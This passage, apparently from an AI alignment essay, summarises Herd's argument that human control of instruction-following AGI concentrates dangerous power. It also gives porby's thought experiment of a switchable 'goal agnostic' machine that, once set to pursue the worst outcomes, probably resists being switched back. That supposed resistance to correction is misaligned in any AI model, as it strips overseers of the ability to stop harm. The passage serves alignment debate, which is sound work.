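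Herd regards human control as a danger in itself. An AGI that follows instructions would give great power to whoever issues them, and believing that people can control such systems might encourage more of them to race to build one. porby makes a similar point with an imaginary machine that has a switch. In one position the machine does nothing, and in the other it tries to bring about the worst possible outcomes. It counts as goal agnostic under a weak form of porby's definition, because turning it on doesn't commit it to any goal. Even if the switch is clearly labelled, the outcome depends on who can reach it, and once somebody has chosen the second position, the machine probably won't let anyone switch it back.
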